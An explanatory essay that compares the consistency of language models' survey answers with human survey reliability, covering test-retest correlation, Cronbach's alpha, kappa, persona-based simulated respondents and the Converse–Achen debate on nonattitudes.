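# Human survey reliability as a yardstick for the consistency of language models

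## Consistency tests and survey reliability

Researchers often give language models survey questions on politics, personality or morals, and they often find that the answers change when they repeat a question, reword it or lay it out differently. A common conclusion is that the models are inconsistent. People also change their answers, and survey researchers have spent more than eighty years measuring how often they do so and under which changes to the survey. Survey researchers call steadiness of measurement "reliability", and the statistics behind it allow a researcher to compare a model's changes of answer with those of people.

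Take one question. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard psychological test of moral outlook, contains the statement "It can never be right to kill a human being". Respondents rate it from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For a comparison of 17 models with 144 people, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, prepared a second version with the same intended meaning: "Taking a human life is always morally wrong." Suppose that a person and a model each rate the original statement twice and the reworded one once, with these invented results:

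| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 4 | 5 |
| Original wording again | 3 | 5 |
| New wording | 4 | 3 |

In a consistency test, a researcher asks a model the same question more than once, in the same or a changed form, and counts how often the answer stays the same. A person might change their answer only when the question is repeated, and a model only when it is reworded. If the researcher compares each later answer with the first, both have one change.

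That count doesn't show how far the answers moved. The person moved by one point and the model by two, but both stayed on the agreeing half of the scale, so a researcher who scored only "agree" or "disagree" would have found no change. The two sentences also differ slightly in meaning. Someone who thinks that killing in self-defence is neither right nor wrong can consistently accept the original and reject the new version. Jung and colleagues recognised this problem, so they gave both versions to human participants and used the participants' rate of unchanged answers as the baseline for the models.

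### A model's own answers and simulated people

The model in the example gave an own-voice answer, meaning that nobody had instructed it to play a person. Researchers also describe a person and tell the model to answer as that person would. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gives a typical opening for such an instruction, "You are a 45-year-old White man", which is followed by details such as party and ideology. Each description produces a simulated respondent, and a few hundred produce a simulated public.

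Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, separates these uses and asks for different evidence for each. Lin calls a model that answers for itself an "evaluation target", and the researcher claims that its behaviour follows some stable pattern. If the model simulates people, it is a "human simulator", and the claim is that its answers match data from a defined human population. The match has to cover the averages, the spread of the answers and the correlations among them.

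Jung and colleagues measured sexism, racism and morality in models because people ask these systems for reference letters, housing tips and advice, and a biased model could do harm in those uses. A low sexism score is reassuring only if the model would still score low when the questions were rephrased. Lin cites work in which models' moral judgments shifted sharply when the experimenters changed a label from "Case 1" to "(A)".

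The consistency of simulated respondents matters because of the research built on them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, list four proposed uses: running quick pilot studies, testing draft questions, calculating sample sizes, and replacing human samples to save money. Measuring opinion change by interviewing a simulated public twice requires simulated people who waver about as much as real ones. Bang and colleagues found that common ways to make simulated people more varied, such as increasing the randomness of the output, made each of them waver too much. With one of their models, a simulated panel interviewed twice showed about twice as much opinion change as real people.

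A simulated survey respondent who never changes an answer is also inaccurate, because real people sometimes change theirs. Bang and colleagues therefore chose their settings with a penalty for being either more or less consistent than people. When a model gives its own answers, there is no human population for it to match, and more consistent answers are not necessarily less faithful.

### Observed score, true score and error

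The usual definition of reliability starts from a very simple model of an answer:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. The name "true score" misleads many newcomers. T is the average of all the answers a respondent would give if someone could put the same question to them endlessly, each time afresh. E is the distance between one particular answer and that average, and it may come from a passing mood, a misread word or a slip of the hand. By this definition E averages out to zero and does not correlate with T, so that over a group of respondents the variances simply add up:

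Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

At a reliability of 0.80, four fifths of the spread in the scores reflects real differences between the respondents and one fifth is error.

Reliability depends on how much true scores vary within the group. If the error variance is 0.25, a group whose true scores have a variance of 1 has a reliability of 1 / 1.25 = 0.80. A group of like-minded people whose true scores have a variance of 0.25 has a reliability of 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50, even though its members answer just as consistently. A single model treated as one respondent has no reliability in this sense, because there are no differences between respondents to put in the numerator. Researchers therefore have to decide first who the respondents are. They might be 17 different models or 600 described people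 played by one model, and the two choices can give very different figures. A set of models trained towards much the same opinions could come out as unreliable even if each model repeated its answers almost perfectly.

A steady distortion does not lower reliability. Acquiescence, for example, is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. If a respondent always has it to the same degree, it is part of the true score, T, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is perfectly repeatable. Validity is the extent to which a score measures what people say it measures. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists validity and reliability as the two basic principles of psychological testing.

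Endless fresh repetitions of a question are a thought experiment for people, who remember their earlier answers, but they come close to describing how a language model works. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software then draws one. If a model puts a probability of 70% on "5" and 30% on "3", its true score is the average, 4.4, although it never gives that answer, and two independent draws will match 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). For models whose internal probabilities are open to inspection, Bang and colleagues read off the probability of each answer option and compute reliability exactly, without repeated interviews.

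### What varies: occasion, wording, item or rater

Nobody can observe T in a human respondent, so survey researchers estimate reliability indirectly. They vary one thing that shouldn't matter and measure how much the scores change.

To measure test-retest reliability, researchers ask the same respondents the same questions on two occasions and correlate the answers. If the true scores T don't change, the errors on the two occasions are independent of each other, and the observed scores X have the same variance both times, then the two sets of answers share only T. Their covariance is therefore Var(T), and dividing it by Var(X) gives their correlation, which equals the reliability.

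People's opinions rarely all stay the same between a survey and its retest. Some respondents change their minds in the interval, which was ten days in one of the surveys that Bang and colleagues used and two years in another. The retest correlation counts this real change as error, so Bang and colleagues treat the human figure as a lower bound. Memory can raise the correlation, since respondents who recall their earlier answer may repeat it. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their own human baseline, because their participants answered both wordings in one session, with other tests in between.

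For a model that keeps nothing between sessions, a second occasion is just another run. Lin lists what can differ between runs: the random draw of the text, small rounding differences, and unannounced updates by the provider. Many experimenters set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 so that the software always takes the most probable continuation. Lin warns that this does not replace a retest, because answers can still differ from call to call and an unannounced update can change them all at once. A single setting may also misrepresent how the system usually behaves, and a temperature of 0 does not test sensitivity to wording.

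Some research software stores a model's replies and reuses them when it receives an identical question, so a retest can show perfect stability even though the model ran only once. Lin recommends 5 to 100 separate runs, depending on how much the answers vary, or running the model until the average is precise enough, for instance to within 0.2 on a five-point scale.

The alternate-forms method gives respondents two differently worded versions of a question, or of a whole test, that are meant to measure the same thing. The classical estimate of reliability is the correlation between the two scores. Jung and colleagues use the term "alternate forms" but compute the fraction of answers that stay exactly the same. Both measures are reasonable, but they are not interchangeable, so a reader who sees "alternate-form reliability" in a paper about models has to check which one the paper reports.

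Cronbach's alpha varies the item. It requires only one sitting, and it rests on the idea that if several questions measure the same thing, people who score high on one should score high on the others. For a scale of k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Suppose a scale has four items, each with a variance of 1. If every pair correlates at 0.4, the total score has a variance of 4 + 12 × 0.4 = 8.8, and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/8.8), or about 0.73. If the items are uncorrelated, the total has a variance of 4 and alpha is 0. Adding more items of the same quality raises alpha by an amount the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

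Alpha depends heavily on what a scale's items have in common. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's data from 263 Lithuanian employees, an 18-item questionnaire on attitudes to change at work had an alpha of 0.92. An 18-item questionnaire on work performance had an alpha of only 0.72, although its three parts scored 0.79 to 0.86 separately. The parts cover different things, including task performance and counterproductive behaviour, so the items are less consistent as a whole.

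Alpha is the awkward one to carry over to models. It needs a sample of respondents who differ from one another, and Jung and colleagues, who treat each model as one individual, left it out because it is unclear what a proper sample of models would be. Simulated respondents do supply a sample, but a high alpha among them may be a symptom. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė argue that simulated answers fit together too neatly, which makes such statistics look healthier than the human data would justify. Lin has a similar suspicion: a very high value can mean that the model is producing one coherent story instead of responding to each item. (Lin also prefers a related coefficient, McDonald's omega, which does not assume that every item reflects the underlying trait equally strongly.)

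The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the usual choice when several raters score the same people and the question is how much it matters who did the rating. In its simplest form,

ICC = variance between respondents / (variance between respondents + variance within respondents)

This is the reliability ratio with all variation within a respondent treated as error. Repeated runs of a model can replace the raters. Bang and colleagues use a similar formula for their simulated people, comparing the variance between people's average answers with the variance within each person's answers.

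Unlike an ordinary correlation, the simple ICC falls when every score shifts by the same amount. If every respondent scores exactly one point higher the second time, the correlation between the two occasions is 1, because everyone keeps the same position relative to the others. The ICC counts the shift as variation within respondents, so it is 0.6 if the scores on each occasion have a variance of 1.

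Cohen's kappa is also a statistic for raters, but it deals with categories, such as yes and no, where the other coefficients deal with scores. It corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Beyond kappa* defines chance agreement as the rate at which two raters would match if their ratings were unrelated. It equals the share of cases that one rater puts in a category times the share that the other puts there, summed over all categories. In a retest, the two occasions replace the two raters.

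### Why the statistics must not be mixed

Suppose that 100 people answer a yes-or-no question twice. On each occasion 90 of them say yes, and 88 of the 100 give the same answer both times. Only one table fits those figures:

| | Yes the second time | No the second time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes the first time | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| No the first time | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Exact agreement is 88%, but chance alone would produce 82%. If the second answers were unrelated to the first, 81% of people would say yes twice (0.9 × 0.9) and 1% would say no twice (0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. The test-retest correlation, calculated with yes as 1 and no as 0, is also 0.33. The inconsistency is clearest among the ten people who first said no, because only four of them said it again.

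Suppose instead that opinion is evenly split, with 50 of the 100 people saying yes each time and 88 again repeating their answer. Chance agreement falls to 50%, and both kappa and the correlation rise to 0.76, although 12 people changed their answer in both examples. A researcher comparing "88% agreement" for a model with "a reliability of 0.76" for people could not tell from these figures alone whether the results were identical or very different.

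Kappa is not necessarily a more accurate measure of consistency than exact agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces the gap between the two to cases where most subjects fall into one category, which can make kappa behave oddly. If 90 of 100 people say yes twice and the other ten switch, five in each direction, agreement is 90% but kappa is slightly below zero. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports a more basic objection, that the chance correction treats raters as if they were always guessing. The 90 people may say yes because they firmly believe it, but kappa does not account for that. A low kappa on a lopsided question means that the answers do little to distinguish one respondent from another, but it is weak evidence that the respondents have no settled view.

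Correcting for chance agreement is even harder with a single model. With people, the table covers many respondents' answers to one question. A single model is only one respondent, so the table has to cover many questions, and chance agreement then depends on how many of them happen to favor a yes answer. If a model answers yes to everything, its exact agreement and chance agreement are both 100%, so its kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero).

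Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulated counterparts of 1,052 American adults and had the adults answer everything again after two weeks. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, people repeated their exact answer 79.5% of the time. Their retest correlation was 0.76 on questions with ordered options and 0.88 on yes-or-no questions. Guessing the most common answer for everybody would have matched 59.3% of the answers, which means that much of the 79.5% agreement could be reached without knowing anything about the individual.

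On a personality test, the same people reached a consistency of 0.95, higher than any of the survey figures, but this is a different kind of correlation. Park and colleagues computed it within each person, across that person's scores on five traits, so it is high when someone's profile keeps its shape, for example when they again come out as more agreeable than anxious. Many people's profiles have broadly the same shape, which alone raises the correlation. Simulations given only a person's demographic details had a correlation of 0.73 with the real profiles, yet their average error was about the same as from assigning everyone the sample mean. The 0.95 is therefore not the reliability of a trait score across people.

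A fair comparison between people and models needs the same statistic, computed over the same kind of unit, with the same thing varied. The model in the opening example went from 5 to 3 when the wording changed, which a researcher can report as one changed answer or as a change of two points on a six-point scale. Either number is meaningful only in comparison with another, so the researcher has to decide what to compare it with.

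## Three views of the standard a model should meet

Researchers disagree about how consistent a model should be. Some ask only that it match people. Others expect its answer to stay the same under any change to the question that preserves the meaning, even if people's answers would shift. Still others doubt that human reliability figures mean much when the respondent is a model.

### People as the pass mark

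The case for a human benchmark is that failing a consistency test doesn't show that a model lacks stable opinions if ordinary people fail the same test. A researcher may conclude that a model has no stable opinion because it changes its answer when the order of the response options is reversed. But if ordinary people do the same, that reasoning would show that they have no stable opinions either, so anyone who thinks most people do have them has to reject it.

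In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) raise this issue about "prompt brittleness", the tendency of a model's output to change a lot after a small change in the prompt (the text a user gives it). Most researchers had assumed that only models have this problem, and few had checked. If people have it too, Li and colleagues ask, "should prompt brittleness in LLMs be considered problematic?" They also see reason to expect some brittleness, because models learn from human writing and so their outputs ought to reflect some of the variation among people.

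This argument defends a model against only one accusation. A model that changes its answers no more often than people do may still have no opinions. A critic can also accept that many people may have no settled view on the questions surveys ask, in which case matching their consistency is a poor sign that a model has one. The human benchmark needs no such defence for simulated respondents, because their purpose is to resemble people.

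Early comparisons between models and people looked at scores rather than consistency. In *Who Is ChatGPT?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave five models thirteen psychological scales and compared the results with published human averages. The averages for the main personality test came from pupils at six Chinese high schools, those for narcissism and similar traits came from 470 American psychology undergraduates, and those for sex roles came from 151 workers in Canada. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these groups represents humanity in general.

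In *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not*, Ai, He and colleagues (2024) went further and required a model's questionnaire answers to be about as reliable as a person's before they would study its personality. They started with twelve models and immediately excluded five that gave unusable answers, such as the same number for every statement. They then tested the other seven, along with 16 people, on 80 statements covering five personality traits.

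They used two measures. For "logical consistency" they reversed the scores of the negatively worded statements and counted, trait by trait, how many answers fell on the same side of the scale's midpoint. At least half the answers on each trait must fall on one side, so the lowest possible count is 41 out of 80. They rescaled the count to run from 0 to 1:

consistency = (statements on the same side − 41) / 39

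For split-half reliability, they divided the questionnaire into two matching halves, correlated the scores on the halves, and used the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full questionnaire. Both measures show how well the answers to different statements fit together, and neither involves asking anything twice.

| | Consistency | Split-half reliability | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
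| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Yes |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.97 | 0.88 | Yes |
| ChatGLM3 | 0.82 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Vicuna-13b | 0.79 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Vicuna-33b | 0.64 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Mistral-7b | 0.46 | 0.66 | No |
| Zephyr-7b | 0.28 | 0.64 | No |
| Average of 16 people | 0.73 | 0.69 | |
| Lowest of 16 people | 0.49 | 0.57 | |

Ai and colleagues required a model to be "around the human level" but gave no number. Their decisions fit a cut-off at the lowest person's score. If that was the cut-off, Mistral-7b missed it by one statement. By the formula, it had 59 statements on the same side, and the lowest-scoring person had 60. They admitted Vicuna-33b, although Mistral-7b did better on split-half reliability.

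The lowest human score makes a poor pass mark because it tends to fall as the sample grows, so a researcher could make the test easier just by recruiting more people. The average is safer. With 16 people and a standard deviation of 0.13, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.80, which is tolerable. But if models had to reach the human average, Vicuna-33b would fail. Jung and colleagues used a third rule for their reworded questions and flagged a model only if it would count as an outlier among people. If human scores follow a bell curve, that limit is about 2.7 standard deviations below the average, or 0.38 here, and Mistral-7b would pass.

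So four, five or six of the seven models could pass when compared with the same 16 people, depending on the rule. Those people were all students and native speakers of Chinese, and their scores can give a rough average for people like them. But a pass mark of this kind needs to be based on how low an ordinary person's score may go, which their scores can't show.

The comparison also favours the models. Ai and colleagues put each statement to a model ten times under each of five sets of instructions, then averaged the valid answers and rounded the result. Averaging removes much of the random error from the models' answers, whereas the people presumably answered only once. A smaller problem is that the paper describes reversing an answer as subtracting it from 7, which turns a neutral 4 into a 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. (Subtracting from 8 would leave it at 4.) If Ai and colleagues calculated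 the scores that way, some neutral answers ended up below the midpoint, and with a margin of one statement this could have decided who passed.

None of this refutes the principle, but it does mean that "as consistent as a person" is an incomplete standard until someone specifies which people, what point in their distribution, and what conditions.

### No change at all

The strictest standard comes from research on models' factual knowledge. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) define a model's consistency as "the invariance of its behavior under meaning-preserving alternations in its input". They tested BERT and similar older models, which fill in a missing word. A consistent model should complete "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on" with the same network. If it completes one with NBC and the other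 with ABC, the two answers contradict each other.

They wanted this because researchers at the time hoped to use language models as knowledge bases, which users could query in ordinary language instead of a database's own code. That only works if the wording of a query doesn't affect the answer. Two different networks can't both have shown the first episode, so a model that names both must be wrong at least once, whether or not television viewers make the same mistake.

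Elazar and colleagues wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's place of birth, an average of nearly nine wordings per relation. They measured consistency only for relations with a single correct answer, because two different answers to a question such as which country borders Greece may both be right. A set of n wordings has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the score is the percentage of pairs on which the model gives the same answer. One different answer can lower this score considerably. A model that gives the same answer to eight of nine wordings and a different answer to the ninth agrees on 28 of 36 pairs, or 78%. The best model in the study, BERT-large, scored 61%.

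Elazar and colleagues at one point describe contradiction as "a type of error that humans rarely make", but they didn't measure how often people contradict themselves. The graduate students in their study judged whether pairs of sentences were paraphrases and were not asked for the facts themselves. Human judgment still matters to the standard, because people have to decide which changes preserve meaning. The students accepted 95.5% of the proposed paraphrases, and the researchers used the disagreements to correct the set. Even paraphrases of plain facts therefore needed checking, and it is harder to judge whether two attitude statements mean the same, as the two versions of the statement about killing showed.

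*The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) uses an improved version of the same collection of sentences and keeps the same definition, counting a model as consistent if its answer stays the same when the query is paraphrased.

A model can be perfectly consistent without being accurate. Elazar and colleagues included a dummy model that always gives the most common answer for a relation, for example the same city for everybody's birthplace. It scored 100% on consistency and 23% on accuracy. They therefore added a stricter measure, which counts a fact as correct only if the model answers correctly under every wording. BERT-large got 66% of the facts right under at least one wording, 48% under the standard wording and 29.5% under all of them. Opinion questions have no correct answers, so researchers can't use accuracy to tell whether consistent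 answers reflect a firm view or just a habit of repeating the same answer.

Moving from facts to opinions also weakens the argument, because rating a statement 4 one day and 5 the next isn't a contradiction the way naming two networks is. Invariance still has a practical use when a model answers in its own voice, since two people who ask for the same advice in different words should not get opposite recommendations. When a model simulates respondents, invariance makes sense only for changes that real people wouldn't react to either, perhaps a different punctuation mark.

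Jung and colleagues use both standards in one paper. They compare models with a human baseline on reworded questions, but expect a consistency of 1 when they reverse the answer options or change the final punctuation, because earlier research found little or no effect of such changes on people. The apparently absolute standard is therefore also a human benchmark, with an assumed human score of 100%. That assumption can be wrong, since Li and colleagues found that reversing answer labels, which they had classed in advance as a neutral change, significantly shifted people's ratings of how offensive a text was. This result weakens the case for invariance only if that case depends on people being invariant, rather than on invariance being desirable for its own sake.

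### Whether human tests apply to models

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, reject the comparison at an earlier stage. They think researchers make an "ontological error" when they give a model a human personality test and read the score as a measurement of the human trait. Their analogy is a heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

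The argument depends on how psychologists build a test. They start with a theory of some human trait and write items that should reflect it. They then give the items to a sample from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, check whether the answers vary together as the theory predicts, and revise the items until the answers do. Their findings about the test apply to that population, so they check it again before using it on a new group of people. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that nobody can assume a test will pass that check when the new group consists of language models.

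The property they check for is "measurement invariance". The name is unfortunate here, because it has nothing to do with whether answers survive a change of wording. It means that a test works in the same way in two groups. In the simple version that Sühr and colleagues use, an answer X to one item depends on the underlying trait ξ:

X = a + λξ + e

Here a is the item's baseline, e is error, and λ, the "factor loading", is the amount by which the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. Imagine that λ is 0.8 for people on the item "I am talkative" and 0.1 for models. A rating of 5 would then be good evidence of extraversion in a person and almost no evidence of it in a model. Full measurement invariance requires that respondents with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to:

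F(X | ξ = y, group) = F(X | ξ = y)

Sühr and colleagues conclude that without it, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in the two groups, if models have the trait at all.

They also show how easily a model can look human. Many personality tests mix positive and negative items. If a model answers 4 out of 5 to everything, half its answers count as 4 and the other half, after reversal, as 2. Its average is then 3, which falls within the range of averages for the five main traits in one human reference sample (2.89 to 3.66). The model would also score perfectly on consistency when items were repeated or reworded, as long as each item kept its direction.

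A second difficulty is that reliability coefficients need a sample of respondents. Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many adapted from a few originals, so it is unclear whether several versions of one model count as several individuals. Jung and colleagues cite Sühr's work and an earlier paper by Löhn and colleagues (2024) for the doubt about whether a model is an individual or a population.

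A systematic review of this literature by Ye and colleagues found researchers working on both assumptions. Some treat one model as a population. They vary the prompts or give the model hundreds of personas, then calculate Cronbach's alpha over the results. Others treat the model as a single individual and check whether its answers stay the same when they reword the questions or reorder the options. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Models often have an alpha above 0.8 on multiple-choice personality tests but answer inconsistently when researchers reword the questions.

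These results are compatible. If a researcher tells a model to play a shy person and then an outgoing one, the personas create large differences between "respondents", and alpha will be high if the model follows each description across all the items. A high alpha is useful information about simulated respondents, but it is very weak evidence that the model, without a persona, would give the same answer to a differently worded question.

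Ye and colleagues also explain why reliability coefficients mean something different for models than for people. Psychologists usually assume that a human trait is fairly stable, so low reliability counts against the questionnaire. With a model, either the questionnaire or the respondent may be unstable, and researchers can't tell which from one coefficient. Ye and colleagues compare the wider problem to one in cross-cultural psychology, where researchers sometimes use a questionnaire in a new culture without checking that its concepts mean the same there. They treat "personality" in a model as a pattern in its outputs and make no claim about an inner state. Without concluding that the tests are useless, they want researchers to test whether the pattern corresponds to the human trait.

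Their review gives another reason to treat a model's answers in its own voice separately from its simulations of people. It describes work by Han and colleagues, who found that models use partly different internal components to express values learned in training and values they are instructed to express. If this holds generally, good consistency in one use is weak evidence of consistency in the other.

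Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) defend psychological methods in *Machine Psychology*, arguing that behavioural experiments can reveal patterns in models that ordinary performance tests miss. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) supports this kind of research but warns that many psychological tasks rest on assumptions that don't fully hold for machines. It also warns that models may have seen the test items in training. This matters especially for consistency, because a model could repeat a familiar answer to a famous questionnaire item every time but answer differently when the wording changes.

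Sühr and colleagues are convincing about trait scores and about any coefficient that needs a population. Their argument has much less force against a simple count. "The model changed 12 answers out of 100 when the options were in reverse order" is true or false whether or not the model has a personality, and researchers can make the same count with people. Sühr and colleagues themselves see an opportunity in being able to reorder the options and observe the effect on the same model. Their objection applies when someone interprets the 12 changes as evidence about an underlying trait.

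### Four points of disagreement

Evidence could help resolve much of this dispute, starting with whether people pass the tests that models fail. If people almost never changed their answers, a human benchmark and a demand for complete invariance would set nearly the same pass mark. The more often people change their answers, the more the choice of standard matters.

It also matters whether people and models are affected by the same changes to a question. Li and colleagues found that new answer labels affected the answers of both, while typing errors affected people less than models. A model and a person could therefore change the same number of answers but have very different weaknesses. Equal totals would then be weak grounds for calling the model as consistent as a person, and even weaker grounds for using it to simulate one.

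Survey researchers correct for unstable answers with methods such as randomising the order of options, balancing positive and negative items, and averaging over several wordings. If these corrections also work on models, survey methods are useful for models even where human norms are not, and the objections of Sühr and colleagues would apply less widely. If a correction fails on models, that would suggest their errors are structured differently from people's.

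The remaining disagreement is about whether stable answers show belief. Ai and colleagues followed up their questionnaire with 180 everyday situations, each matched to a personality statement, and asked respondents whether they would act in line with the statement or against it. On a seven-point scale, the answers to the statement and the situation were within one point of each other for 85% of pairs among people and 79% for GPT-4. The figure for GPT-3.5-turbo was 51%, although its logical consistency of 0.97 was far above the human average. Two unrelated answers spread evenly over the scale would be that close 39% of the time.

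## How often people give the same answer twice

Between 1956 and 1960, the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan asked the same sample of American adults the same questions about government policy three times, about two years apart. The political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of their answers in 1964 that started a long debate. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

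In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute that followed, Smith (1981) puts the correlations between answers given two years apart at 0.3 to 0.5. The statistic is tau-b, which measures how consistently pairs of respondents keep their order on the answer scale from the first interview to the second. It is 1 if every pair keeps its order and 0 if the first order does not help predict the second.

People's answers about which political party they identified with were much more stable than their answers to any policy question, though the correlation was still below 0.80. Converse found this ironic, because in theory a party is only a means of getting policies. Among the policy questions, answers were most stable on school desegregation and the fair treatment of Black Americans in jobs and housing. They were less stable on foreign aid, and least stable on whether the government should leave electric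 power and housing to private business.

### Guesses, vague questions and mixed feelings

Converse didn't think people had changed their minds. The overall split of opinion hardly moved, so nearly everyone who switched one way would have to be matched by someone who switched the other way. People's answers in 1956 also predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as their 1958 answers did. If opinions had been drifting, four years should have weakened the link more than two. With steady drift and no error in the answers, a correlation of 0.5 after two years should fall to about 0.25 after four.

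He proposed instead that part of the public had firm opinions that never changed, and the rest had no opinion and answered at random. On a typical question, seven people in 20 switch sides. People who answer at random switch half the time, so 14 of the 20 must be answering at random, and seven of those repeat their answer by chance. That leaves six with an opinion.

Converse used the third interview to test this model. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 belongs to the random group, so their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. People who repeated their answer come from both groups, so the correlation between their 1958 and 1960 answers should be positive but well below 1. For the question on power and housing, the model predicted correlations of 0.00 for those who switched and 0.47 for those who repeated their answer, and Converse observed 0.004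 and 0.49. He estimated that fewer than one American in five had a real opinion on the subject. The model fitted the other questions less well, which he attributed to a small third group who had really changed their minds.

Converse also found that people who had brought up a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers on it, nearly as stable as party identification. He suggested that members of Congress would take the same side 18 times in 20. Smith considers the claim about Congress poorly supported, because Converse had never interviewed the same politicians twice and inferred their stability from other data.

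Smith's review contains further signs that some people answer survey questions without having an opinion. When the 1978 General Social Survey asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7% said they didn't know, but 22.4% said so when "don't know" was an explicit option. In a Gallup poll, 96% of Americans gave an opinion on how important a balanced budget was, although a quarter of them didn't know whether the budget was balanced and another 8% wrongly thought it was. The Gallup result is weaker evidence, because a person can sensibly want the government to balance its budget without knowing whether it does.

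Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed inconsistent answers on the questions. Someone may have a definite view of what the government should do about housing and still be unsure what "things like electric power and housing" covers, or whether their view amounts to agreeing with the statement. They may settle these doubts one way in 1956 and another in 1958. Achen modelled each answer as a real opinion plus error from vague questions and response categories, and estimated the size of the error. He concluded that this error, which he called "primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents", explained nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data.

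Converse answered this objection by pointing out that the same questions produced stable answers from people who cared about the subject. He asked how a question could be perfectly reliable for some people and completely unreliable for others. He was right that reliability doesn't depend on the question alone. But his evidence doesn't rule out vagueness as a cause of unstable answers, because people who follow a subject closely may also find it easier to work out what a vague question means.

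Smith thinks both camps drew their distinctions too sharply. "Non-attitude", Converse's term for an answer with no opinion behind it, could apply to someone who has no idea what the question refers to, someone who understands it but doesn't care, or someone who first thinks about it during the interview and gives an honest view. Smith therefore prefers a continuum from no attitude to a firm one.

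Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder took up Achen's side in 2008 with a simple remedy, which was to average a person's answers to many questions on the same broad subject. They found that most people's policy opinions then looked stable. The reason is that independent errors partly cancel out in an average. Take ten questions on economic policy that all reflect one unchanging general leaning, so that any two answers correlate at 0.3, whether they come from the same interview or from different ones. A single question repeated two years later will also correlate at only 0.3. The average of all ten will correlate at 0.81, by the Spearman-Brown formula:

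10 × 0.3 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 0.81

Not everyone agreed that this settled the matter, and the example suggests one reason. A person can have a stable leaning on economic policy in general but no stable opinion on public housing, so the average doesn't show what voters think about public housing. A stable average is good evidence against the claim that most people answer political questions at random, but only weak evidence that they have a settled answer to each one.

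Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed that most people are conflicted over most political issues and answer survey questions from whatever ideas are uppermost in their minds. They gave up the assumption that most people have opinions as specific as the questions. A person might think of high rents in one interview and high taxes in the next, and so sincerely support public housing the first time and oppose it the second. On this view, the person has a stable stock of considerations, with more on one side than the other, but no fixed answer to the question.

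This account can reproduce Converse's figures as well as his own model does. Imagine that everybody leans one way or the other, half of them towards yes and half towards no, and that on each occasion they have a 77% chance of answering in line with their leaning. Nobody has a fixed answer and nobody answers completely at random. The table compares this public with Converse's, in which 30% have firm opinions and 70% toss a coin:

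| Share giving the same answer | Firm opinions and random answers | Everyone leans 77% |
|---|---|---|
| In two interviews | 65% | 65% |
| In all three interviews | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| In all four interviews | 39% | 36% |

These two publics can't be distinguished with three interviews. Converse's test on the switchers and the repeaters doesn't separate them either, because both publics produce the same pair of correlations, 0.00 and 0.46. Their answers would differ in a fourth interview, but a sample of 1,000 people would be too small to detect the difference reliably.

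Converse considered whether his "random" respondents were really torn between the two sides, but he called the idea absurd because it would require them all to be in perfect conflict over a question most of them had never thought about. He added that he didn't need people with intermediate leanings to explain his data. That is true, but the table shows that the two extreme groups aren't needed either, and a 77% leaning is far from perfect conflict. A language model's randomly drawn answers can follow the same pattern.

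### Separating error from change

All these researchers needed to separate error in the answers from real changes of mind, which a single retest correlation lumps together. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that a third interview makes it possible to separate them, given some assumptions. Valera's *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* gives the derivation.

Let ρ be the reliability of the question. Let s12 be the correlation between people's true scores in the first and second interviews, and s23 the correlation between their true scores in the second and third. Heise calls these correlations "stabilities", because they describe the opinions themselves and leave out the error. An observed answer correlates with the true score behind it at √ρ. To get from one observed answer to another, we have to pass through √ρ twice, once at each end, so each observed correlation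 contains ρ once:

r12 = ρ × s12

r23 = ρ × s23

r13 = ρ × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two gives ρ² × s12 × s23. Dividing that by the third cancels both stabilities and leaves

reliability = ρ = r12 × r23 / r13

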